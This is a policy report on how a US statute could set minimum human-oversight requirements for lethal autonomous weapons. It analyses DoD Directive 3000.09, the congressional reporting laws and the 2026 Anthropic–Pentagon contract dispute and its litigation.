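# Legislative limits on lethal autonomous weapons: what a US law on human oversight could require and how compliance could be verified

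## Autonomous weapons and the rules that can bind them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. United States policy does not prohibit the armed forces from developing or using such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the subject, a short briefing for lawmakers. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War by the executive since 2025) issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The department can rewrite the directive or waive parts of it. During 2026, several members of Congress proposed a statutory floor, a minimum standard of human oversight that the department could exceed but not lower by itself.

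### Selecting and engaging a target

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. An engagement is a single use of force against a target. If a pilot picks out the aircraft that a missile chases, the pilot has selected the target, even though the missile may steer itself for many kilometers. The department classifies weapons by the part a person plays in selecting and engaging targets, so a crude weapon can count as more autonomous than a sophisticated one.

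A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. One example is the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, or drone that can circle over an area before diving into a target and exploding. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that operators flew earlier versions most of the way and gave up control only at the final dive, when the drone could keep pursuing the chosen target even if the data link failed. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. Crews must use these missiles in a way that maximizes the chance that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on.

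An operator-supervised weapon selects targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Anduril, an American defense company, has marketed its Altius drones this way, with an "operator on the loop" who can intervene while the drone carries out the whole mission. But Just Security reports that the company's chief executive described a stricter practice in a 2023 interview, in which the operator must decide whether to attack once the drone has found a possible target. An Altius used that way is semi-autonomous. A weapon's category therefore depends partly on the military's rules for using it, and an inspector could not tell which rules applied by examining the drone alone.

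Some autonomous weapons have no human supervisor. Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, is arguably one of them. Much of the public debate uses the terms human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for unsupervised ones.

### A drone sent to find radars

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search a 10-by-10-kilometer area for one hour and attack any air-defense radar it finds. The enemy may jam the drone's radio link.

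The commander has chosen a place, a period and a type of target, but no particular radar. The Department of Defense defines a specific target group as a discrete set of things, such as one particular flotilla of ships, and expressly excludes a type of target, such as a model of tank. "Any air-defense radar" is a type of target, so the drone is an autonomous weapon regardless of how small the area is or how short the period.

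The same drone with the same software would be classified differently if its mission changed slightly. If scouts had already located one radar and an operator had designated it, the drone would be semi-autonomous. It would also be semi-autonomous if it had to send back an image of each radar and hold its fire unless it received approval. If an operator could watch a live picture and abort the attack, the drone would be operator-supervised for as long as the link lasted.

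Jamming complicates that last case. Under the directive, operators of a supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon fails, and the listed causes of failure include jamming and degraded communications. A drone that keeps attacking after it loses the link hardly meets that requirement, while one that breaks off or flies home might. Yet the Congressional Research Service gives operations without reliable communications as the main expected military use of weapons of this kind, and in 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly choose and attack targets with no radio contact. A law requiring live approval of every attack would rule out the radar-hunting drone in the conditions it was built for, but if the launch decision alone satisfied the law, the drone could carry out attacks for up to an hour without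 a person considering each one.

### Who makes a rule and who can change it

Four kinds of rule could restrict the drone.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The Department of Defense | The department, on its own initiative or on the president's order |
| Contract term | The department and a vendor | The two parties by agreement; either may also decline to renew |
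| Statute | Both chambers of Congress and the president, or Congress alone over a veto | Congress, by the same procedure |
| Treaty | The states that negotiate and join it; in the United States two-thirds of voting senators must consent | The member states together, though one state can usually withdraw |

A directive is soft law in that the executive sets it for itself and can change or waive it without a vote in Congress. The Department of Defense has already changed its directive on autonomous weapons. In 2012, the only supervised weapons it exempted from its special senior review were those that defended crewed bases and vehicles. The 2023 version also exempts some that defend uncrewed vehicles, a change that made armed robots easier to develop, an analyst told Breaking Defense. On June 5, 2026, the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every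 year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask what the department would do to limit the risks if a revision put weapons into operational use faster, shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026).

Contract terms apply only to the products of the company that signs. A vendor might prohibit the military from using its software to choose targets without a person's approval, but that restriction would end with the contract and would not cover software the department bought from a competitor. The government also sets terms for vendors. According to Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary, the same presidential order directs agencies to bar vendors by contract from disabling mission-critical systems without federal approval,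 and to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the order.

A statute binds the Pentagon until Congress changes it, but the executive keeps whatever powers Congress has not restricted. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters meant to unite the military's scattered drone programs, illustrates both points. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon needs a statute to create a command of that rank. The officials in charge nevertheless wrote in a November memo that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." A vaguely worded oversight law would leave the executive similar discretion.

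No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations agreement whose members decide by consensus, so one government can block a text. Several states want binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. American delegates have kept to the standard in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty, has also urged the United States to adopt a national law and to limit its use of waivers under the directive in the meantime.

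### From committee drafts to a negotiated defense bill

A proposal on autonomous weapons can become law as a separate bill, but it is more likely to pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending levels. By fiscal 2025, Congress had enacted an NDAA for 64 fiscal years in a row. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, describes it as one of the few bills that Congress treats as obligatory each year, which is why sponsors of smaller measures try to add their text to it.

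The House and Senate armed services committees each prepare a draft, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the procedure explains. Subcommittees amend and approve their portions, and then the full committee amends and approves the whole draft. The Senate committee does most of this behind closed doors. Each draft can go to its chamber's floor for more amendments. Both chambers must pass identical text before the president can sign it, so negotiators drawn mainly from the two committees settle the differences, traditionally in a conference committee. Members can debate a conference report but cannot amend it. A provision that one committee adopted in June can therefore be dropped by December without a separate vote in either chamber.

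The Senate committee reported its draft of the 2027 bill on June 16, 2026, the House passed its version on July 22, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on December 8.

### What a statutory floor must settle

However Congress passes it, a law that sets a minimum standard for human oversight must specify which weapons it covers, what a person must do, who may waive that duty, who is exempt from it, and what evidence shows compliance.

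What a law covers depends on how it defines an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's definition would cover the radar-hunting drone, but not when the drone is sent against one designated radar. Some missions are harder to classify. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is uncertain whether drones that search the area for them one by one are still attacking a group that a person selected. Mobile radars raise the same difficulty. Drafters also have to decide whether to cover decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for a person to approve but do not fire. The Pentagon's directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, or to mines or cyber capabilities.

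The human duty can range from approving each engagement to making one careful decision at launch. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately loose. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that judgment means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who studied the 10-kilometer square, judged the risk to civilians acceptable and launched the drone could plausibly claim to have met that standard. There is a military argument for leaving the standard open, since a crew defending a ship against missiles has seconds to decide and a commander planning a radar hunt may have hours. But an open standard gives an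 outside reviewer no fixed act to look for. Evidence can confirm or refute a claim that an operator approved a particular radar as a target, but it mostly can't settle whether the level of judgment was appropriate.

Waivers and exemptions both release the department from a duty. With a waiver, an official sets a requirement aside in a particular case, so there is someone to question and a date to report. An exemption removes a whole category of weapon from the requirement in advance, without a decision in each case. Under the directive, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need," and officials could easily treat the discovery of a new belt of enemy radars as such a case. If Congress wrote a strict duty but kept a waiver that broad, the duty would apply mainly in peacetime.

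The department holds most of the evidence. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said publicly that no weapon had needed the directive's senior review. Officials became less forthcoming after the 2023 revision. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that one official declined to comment on any particular weapon, and another confirmed that reviews had begun but indicated that the details were classified. Members of the armed services committees can receive classified reports that the public cannot, so a law has to specify who can see the evidence as well as what the department must keep.

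### Checking compliance and testing weapons

Compliance verification means using evidence to establish whether people followed a rule on human oversight. It differs from the engineering "verification and validation" in the directive. That process and the directive's operational tests are meant to give confidence that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it.

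On a test range, engineers could measure how often the radar-hunting drone mistakes an airport's radar for a military one, whether it stays inside its square, and what it does when they jam the link. They could not learn whether a commander in a later war knew that an airport lay inside the square, or whether anyone was watching the screen. The drone's accuracy on a mission also doesn't establish whether people followed the law. It might hit the wrong radar even though everyone had done what the law required, or destroy only enemy radars while its assigned supervisor was out of the room.

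The senior review falls somewhere between the two. Before the department fields an autonomous weapon, the reviewing officials must verify that its controls and the accompanying training allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment. Checking whether they exercised that judgment on a given day requires mission records of who ordered the launch and what they knew, when the link failed, and what the operator could see before the drone attacked.

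## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the laws requiring reports on it

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The standards catalog GlobalSpec lists later versions from May 2017 and January 2023. The 2017 changes were apparently small, because Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, calls the 2023 version the first major update to the policy. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the original directive, and by 2023 was director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

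Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the update lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding a flow chart, a set of ethical principles and a standing working group. Advocates and experts told the outlet that these additions turned a vague review process into one that officials could carry out, but that the department had imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The 2023 version was in effect when lawmakers wrote the reporting laws now in force.

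### The duty to allow human judgment

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ..." Because this requirement applies to design, a weapon satisfies it if the controls, software and planned use let people exercise judgment, whether or not they do so on a given mission.

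The directive also says that anyone who authorizes, directs or carries out the use of such a weapon must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that tell forces when they may open fire. The department's February 2020 ethical principles for AI add that personnel will exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care." All of these rules depend on the word "appropriate," which the directive's glossary does not define.

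None of them requires a person to approve each shot. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person judges the conditions and decides whether to send the weapon, which may then act on its own. The analysts add that requiring human judgment does not mean requiring a human in the loop. The directive supports their reading because it sets out how officials may approve weapons that choose their own targets. If "appropriate levels of human judgment" meant that a person had to approve every engagement, no autonomous weapon could pass the review, and there would be little reason to hold a review.

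Some of the directive's other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The controls must show trained operators which actions they have to perform and which the weapon will perform, report the weapon's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgment and use the weapon with care.

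The directive also accepts some risk. It tells designers to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, but the glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. Unintended engagements include attacks on people or objects the commander did not mean to target, and civilian damage beyond what the law of war and the commander's orders allow.

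### Two reviews by senior officials

An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs senior approval twice, in addition to the approvals any new weapon requires. Before formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

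Formal development begins at "Milestone B" in a major program, the decision point after which a contractor engineers the actual product, and after a preliminary design review in smaller programs. A military service can therefore build and fly demonstration models before any of the three officials has approved the idea. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, including through a prototype program, but it excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

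At each stage the officials must verify seven points, which overlap but do not match exactly.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets people exercise appropriate judgment in the planned way of using the weapon | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks for input | No separate finding |
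| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate finding |
| Failure and tampering | The design addresses both | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in conditions, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that staff can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Training | No separate finding | Operators and commanders have adequate training and use it |
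| Controls | No separate finding | Trained operators can readily understand them |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | The weapon's use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review mostly concerns designs and plans. The second requires evidence, since the department must have "demonstrated" that people can exercise judgment with the finished weapon. The directive sets no minimum standard for that demonstration, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum time for an operator to react. But it makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability," so the department could set numbers outside the directive. An outside reviewer would need those numbers and the test results to judge whether an approval was reasonable.

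The working group that supports the three officials has members from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff, all of whom must be federal employees or serving military personnel. Human Rights Watch complained in 2023 that the department had not made clear who decides whether a weapon needs a review. The directive only partly settles this. The head of the military service or agency responsible for a weapon must submit it for review if the rules require approval, and that service or agency can ask the working group for advice on whether approval is required.

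The acquisition under secretary must also ensure that department guidance requires officials to document any decision that a weapon is exempt, ideally before development and again before fielding. These records could help an investigator, because they would show how the program's managers classified the weapon before anything went wrong. But the directive does not require officials to send them to the senior reviewers or to Congress.

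A new version of an approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. That wording allows routine maintenance without new reviews, but it is hard to apply to software that changes often. Ten small updates could add up to a substantial change even though no single update seems to require a review.

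### Exemptions and the waiver

The directive exempts four categories of weapon from the senior reviews:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles and ships against attacks that arrive very quickly or in overwhelming numbers.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels.
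- Autonomous weapons that use only nonlethal, nonkinetic force against equipment, as a radio jammer does.

The two defensive exemptions cover only attacks on materiel, or objects such as incoming missiles. A ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles under a sailor's supervision can be exempt, but a mode for shooting at people on shore would need senior approval. The exemption for crewed bases and ships is limited to "local defense" and to sudden or massed attacks, while the exemption for uncrewed vehicles has neither limit. Regional commanders must make sure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its category without specific approval.

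Exempt weapons remain subject to the human judgment standard, the testing rules and legal review. They skip only the two rounds of senior approval.

In cases of "urgent military need," any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. As written, the waiver covers the review section and the paragraph that requires senior approval. It does not cover the requirement to design for human judgment, the separate testing section or the rule that commanders follow the law of war. In practice, though, senior officials rely on the reviews to find out whether a program has met those other requirements, so a weapon could be fielded under a waiver without any senior official having checked that it meets them.

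The directive does not define urgent military need, limit how long a waiver may last, or require the officials to complete the review later. The deputy secretary also has unusual control over the policy, because the same office issued the rules and can waive them. Kathleen Hicks approved the directive as deputy secretary in January 2023.

### Applying the directive to the radar-hunting drone

Suppose the Air Force wants to develop the radar-hunting drone. The program's managers would begin with the directive's flow chart.

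They would first have to say whether an earlier approval covers the drone or whether they intend it only for semi-autonomous use. Neither is true of a new drone that selects its own radar targets. Adding a mode in which an operator designates one radar would not change this, because the reviews also apply to weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

The exemption for local defense of a base or ship does not cover a drone that flies out to attack radars. The managers might argue that the drone defends American uncrewed aircraft, since the radars guide missiles toward them, and the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles does not require the defense to be local. That would stretch the exemption's wording. They would also need an operator able to stop an attack in time, even though the enemy may be jamming the link. The drone would qualify for the nonlethal exemption if it carried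 a jammer instead of an explosive, but with a warhead it needs both reviews.

At the first review, the officials would ask how a commander would plan a mission. The planning software might display known airports inside the search area and let the commander exclude them. The officials would also have to verify that the drone's targeting method accounts for the risk of hitting a civilian radar.

They would then consider what happens when the drone loses contact. If jamming also disrupts its navigation so that it cannot keep its attack inside the square, the drone must break off, because it cannot get new instructions from an operator. But losing the radio link alone does not require an unsupervised drone to stop. If it can still determine its position and has time left, it may attack a radar that no person has looked at, provided the officials approved it for that kind of mission.

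Before fielding the drone, the department would have to demonstrate all this with the finished model and trained crews. Testers might have commanders plan mock missions, or feed the drone signals from airport and weather radars. The department would also have to show that engineers could quickly reprogram the drone if it began to misidentify one of those radars.

Once the officials approve the drone for fielding, they do not have to review individual missions. A commander could send 200 drones into 200 different squares if those missions matched the approved use. Whoever ordered each launch would have to exercise judgment and care, but the directive does not set a minimum rank for that person. The drone would probably need new reviews if the military later wanted it to hunt missile launchers, or to search a crowded port when the officials had approved it for open desert.

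If a war begins before testing is finished and the deputy secretary grants a waiver requested by the vice chairman, the drone can enter service without the second review. The testing rules still formally apply, but the three officials no longer have to verify the results before the first combat launch.

### What Congress has required the Pentagon to report

Congress began to legislate on the directive when the Defense Department was disclosing little about its reviews, as DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023) noted.

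Lawmakers responded with three reporting requirements, one in each of the next three defense authorization acts. Under all three, the information goes to the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of the House and Senate.

Since December 2023, *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) has required the secretary of defense to brief the committees on any modification to the directive, and the reasons for it, within 30 days after making it. This ensures that the committees hear about a new version and can question officials about anything the department has removed. But the department can put the change into effect before the briefing, and the law gives the committees no power to delay it. Section 251 also refers only to Directive 3000.09, whereas the two later laws cover successor documents as well. If the department canceled the directive and issued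 a replacement under another number, its lawyers could argue that it had not modified anything.

A year later the U.S. Congress, in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, required an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Each report must list:

- weapons that senior officials have approved for use, with the dates;
- weapons that received a waiver of the review, with the dates;
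- weapons still under review;
- weapons that officials did not approve.

The committees could see from these lists whether the department uses the process at all. The list of weapons that did not receive approval is especially useful, because only it can show officials stopping a weapon. An empty list would be hard to interpret, though, because the reviewers might approve everything or the services might withdraw doubtful proposals before a formal decision.

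The first report was due by December 31, 2025, and the second is due a year later. The first had to cover all earlier periods the secretary considered relevant, while each later one covers only the time since the previous report. The requirement ends on December 31, 2029. Despite its title, section 1066 does not require any of its four lists to include where the military deployed a weapon, how many times anyone used it or what the operators did. The lists also omit exempt weapons, since these never need an approval or a waiver. A program office that wrongly classified the radar-hunting drone as exempt would keep it out of both the annual report and the senior review.

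*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, which the U.S. Congress passed in December 2025, requires the department to notify the committees in writing within 30 days after it issues a waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the department expects the waiver to last. Congress placed this requirement in the permanent code of military law, as section 130g of title 10, and gave it no end date. The same act expanded the annual reports to identify weapons that are still under legal review, weapons that were stopped by a legal review, and weapons for which officials waived the review.

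The committees will therefore learn of a waiver fairly soon and can ask the deputy secretary to justify it. But they may lose track of it later. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law does not require an update if a waiver lasts longer than anticipated, and that the annual reports might not include waivers from earlier years.

For example, the deputy secretary might waive the radar-hunting drone's review on March 1, 2027, for an expected six months. The committees receive notice by March 31. In September, the department extends the waiver until the fighting ends. It has to send another notice if it treats the extension as a new waiver, but the committees may not be told about the extension if the department treats it as a continuation of the old one. The waiver appears in the report due that December. The 2028 report covers only the period since the 2027 report, so it might omit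 the drone even though crews are still launching it without a completed review. Basumallik and colleagues recommend that Congress require a notice whenever the department extends a waiver, and regular updates on any waiver without a fixed end.

The public may learn much less than the committees. The annual reports and waiver notices must be unclassified, but both may have a classified annex. The secretary decides whether a notice needs one. Neither law requires the department or the committees to publish the unclassified part. The department might, for example, disclose that it had waived the review of one aerial weapon for operational reasons, and put the weapon's name, mission and evidence in the annex. Committee members could read the annex but not discuss it publicly.

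None of the three laws requires information about individual missions. A committee with all the lists and notices could establish that officials approved the drone in June and issued no waiver, but not whether the commander who launched one in August knew about the airport.

### The June 2026 order to revise the directive

Changes to the directive also change what is disclosed under these laws. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, President Donald Trump ordered on June 5, 2026, that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed annually. The memorandum cites the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" as the reason for the annual reviews. The update is meant to ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and chooses systems that fit within the chain of command. The paragraph containing the order does not mention the senior reviews, the exemptions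 or the waiver, so the department could tighten, loosen or keep any of them.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum emphasizes faster adoption of AI, but also calls for clear lines of accountability and for systems that are robust, steerable and controllable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for the use of AI in the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. A commander who fails to supervise a weapon would answer to a more senior commander, who may have approved the mission.

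Earlier orders suggest that the department's leaders wanted fewer restrictions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the order implied that the department would reassess its previous restraints. Basumallik and colleagues quote Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 9, which said that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." That sentence was about AI adoption in general, so it shows Hegseth's priorities but not what he would do with the weapons reviews.

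The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. It is unclear whether the department issued a new version by then or what, if anything, it changed. If it issued one on the last day, section 251 required a briefing to the defense committees by October 3, but the briefing could be private. In late July, Just Security was still publishing arguments about how the department should update the existing definitions.

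The definitions and exempt categories in any new text would deserve as much attention as the waiver. Suppose the department decided that a commander who approves a search area has selected every radar in it. The radar-hunting drone would then count as semi-autonomous without any change to its software, and it would no longer need senior review. The committees would receive one briefing on the new definition, but no later waiver notices for such drones, because the drones would not need a waiver. The annual lists would not have to include them either.

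### The case for a flexible policy

Directive 3000.09 is flexible partly because the weapons it covers differ so much, and partly because the technology changes faster than most laws. The department can correct an unworkable definition without waiting for Congress to agree on new wording. It can also impose restrictions on itself that Congress has not asked for, as it did in 2012 when it established the senior reviews, eleven years before Congress passed the first of the three reporting laws.

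Some defenders of flexibility also expect autonomy to make attacks more precise. In a March 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated functions for identifying and engaging targets can help weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If that is true of a particular weapon, a law requiring a person to approve each engagement could rule out the safer option. The directive allows officials to compare the test results and decide. But the argument depends on those results being good, and the 2018 paper's general claim about such weapons doesn't show whether a given drone will recognize an airport radar.

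Another argument, a strategic one, is that a policy the department can revise in weeks would let it respond sooner than a statute would if competitors developed lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior defense officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop such weapons if its competitors do. The waiver allows an even faster response. If an enemy deployed a new radar network that made crewed flights too dangerous, American pilots could die during a review lasting several months.

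However, the officials who want a weapon quickly work for the same department that writes the policy, conducts the reviews and grants the waivers. Officials are most likely to relax the rules during a war, when they are under the most pressure and outsiders can see the least. Because the department can revise the policy quickly, an official who dislikes a safeguard can remove it as easily as a predecessor added it.

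Congress could keep part of this flexibility while setting minimum requirements in law. The Congressional Research Service lists several options, including writing the directive's requirements into law, requiring more notifications, and restricting funding for developing or using autonomous weapons. One of the 2026 bills, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act, follows the first option by requiring official review before the military uses a weapon. Congress has turned a military policy into law before, when it made the Army's interrogation rules binding.

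Basumallik and colleagues suggest keeping some power to waive or depart from the requirements where rigid rules might do harm. For a more detailed law, they propose a sunset clause, under which it would expire after one or two years unless Congress renewed it. This would give the department an early chance to report problems and make lawmakers reconsider the text while the technology was still familiar to them. But the minimum requirements would lapse if Congress failed to act in time.

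If Congress copied the directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law without defining it, the department could no longer delete the requirement. But the standard would be no clearer, and the department's officials would still be the first to judge whether a single decision to launch the radar-hunting drone met it.

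## The Anthropic contract dispute and the first bills to require human authorization

In early 2026, the Department of Defense and its supplier Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over whether a contract could bar the use of AI in fully autonomous weapons. The department cut ties with Anthropic on February 27. Less than three weeks later, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill that would limit the same uses of AI by law.

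### Two limits on the use of Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic let the military use it for tasks such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those terms were in force when the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

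The limits existed only in the contract. The court found that Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means and could not directly see how the military used its model. If an officer had used Claude to choose targets for an unsupervised drone, the company would probably have learned of it only from the department or the press. The two sides were also arguing about a possible future use. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the department was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other leading general-purpose AI model, in autonomous weapons.

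In the fall of 2025, officials negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. In the AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then extended the demand to every supplier. He told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications," and gave acquisition officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

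The same memo created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements," and it listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09, but the board's authority covers the department's own policies. Congress could put a requirement beyond the board's reach by writing it into statute.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that partially autonomous weapons were vital to defending democracy and that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical too, but that current AI models were "simply not reliable enough" to power the fully autonomous ones. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving the reliability of these systems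 and that the department had not accepted.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement," according to a story republished by Newswav. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the disagreement might have been about definitions. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop "entirely," which may or may not include weapons that choose their own targets while an operator watches. Parnell's "human involvement" could mean approving each target or only ordering the launch. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the department's last offer paired its compromise wording with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will."

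### The blacklisting and the lawsuits

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

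Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the military and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and formally made the designation on March 3.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the memo justifying the designation. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that it had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain." He later explained that at a December 4, 2025, meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms. It also found, on evidence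 the government did not rebut, that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it.

The department had relied on two supply-chain statutes, and Anthropic challenged its use of them in different courts. On August 27, the district court in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and violated one of the statutes. But on September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting under the other statute, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

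Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. Meanwhile, Anthropic remains blacklisted under the second statute. By April the department had canceled its contracts with the company, according to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). But the district court cited news reports from the same month that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

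Neither ruling decided whether the limit on autonomous weapons was sensible. During oral argument in May, Katsas worried that Anthropic's model was "still unpredictable," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He was considering whether the department could reasonably distrust the supplier, but Amodei had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons. The district court ruled mostly for Anthropic but accepted that the department may choose any AI vendor it likes, so Anthropic could win every remaining appeal and still not get its weapons limit back into a military contract.

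### Whether companies should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." In April, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche also objected, writing that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company," in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a company's terms may reflect its commercial interests or its founders' politics.

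Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued on practical grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical software creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. For example, a commander might have planning software from one company and targeting software from another, with different terms for the same mission.

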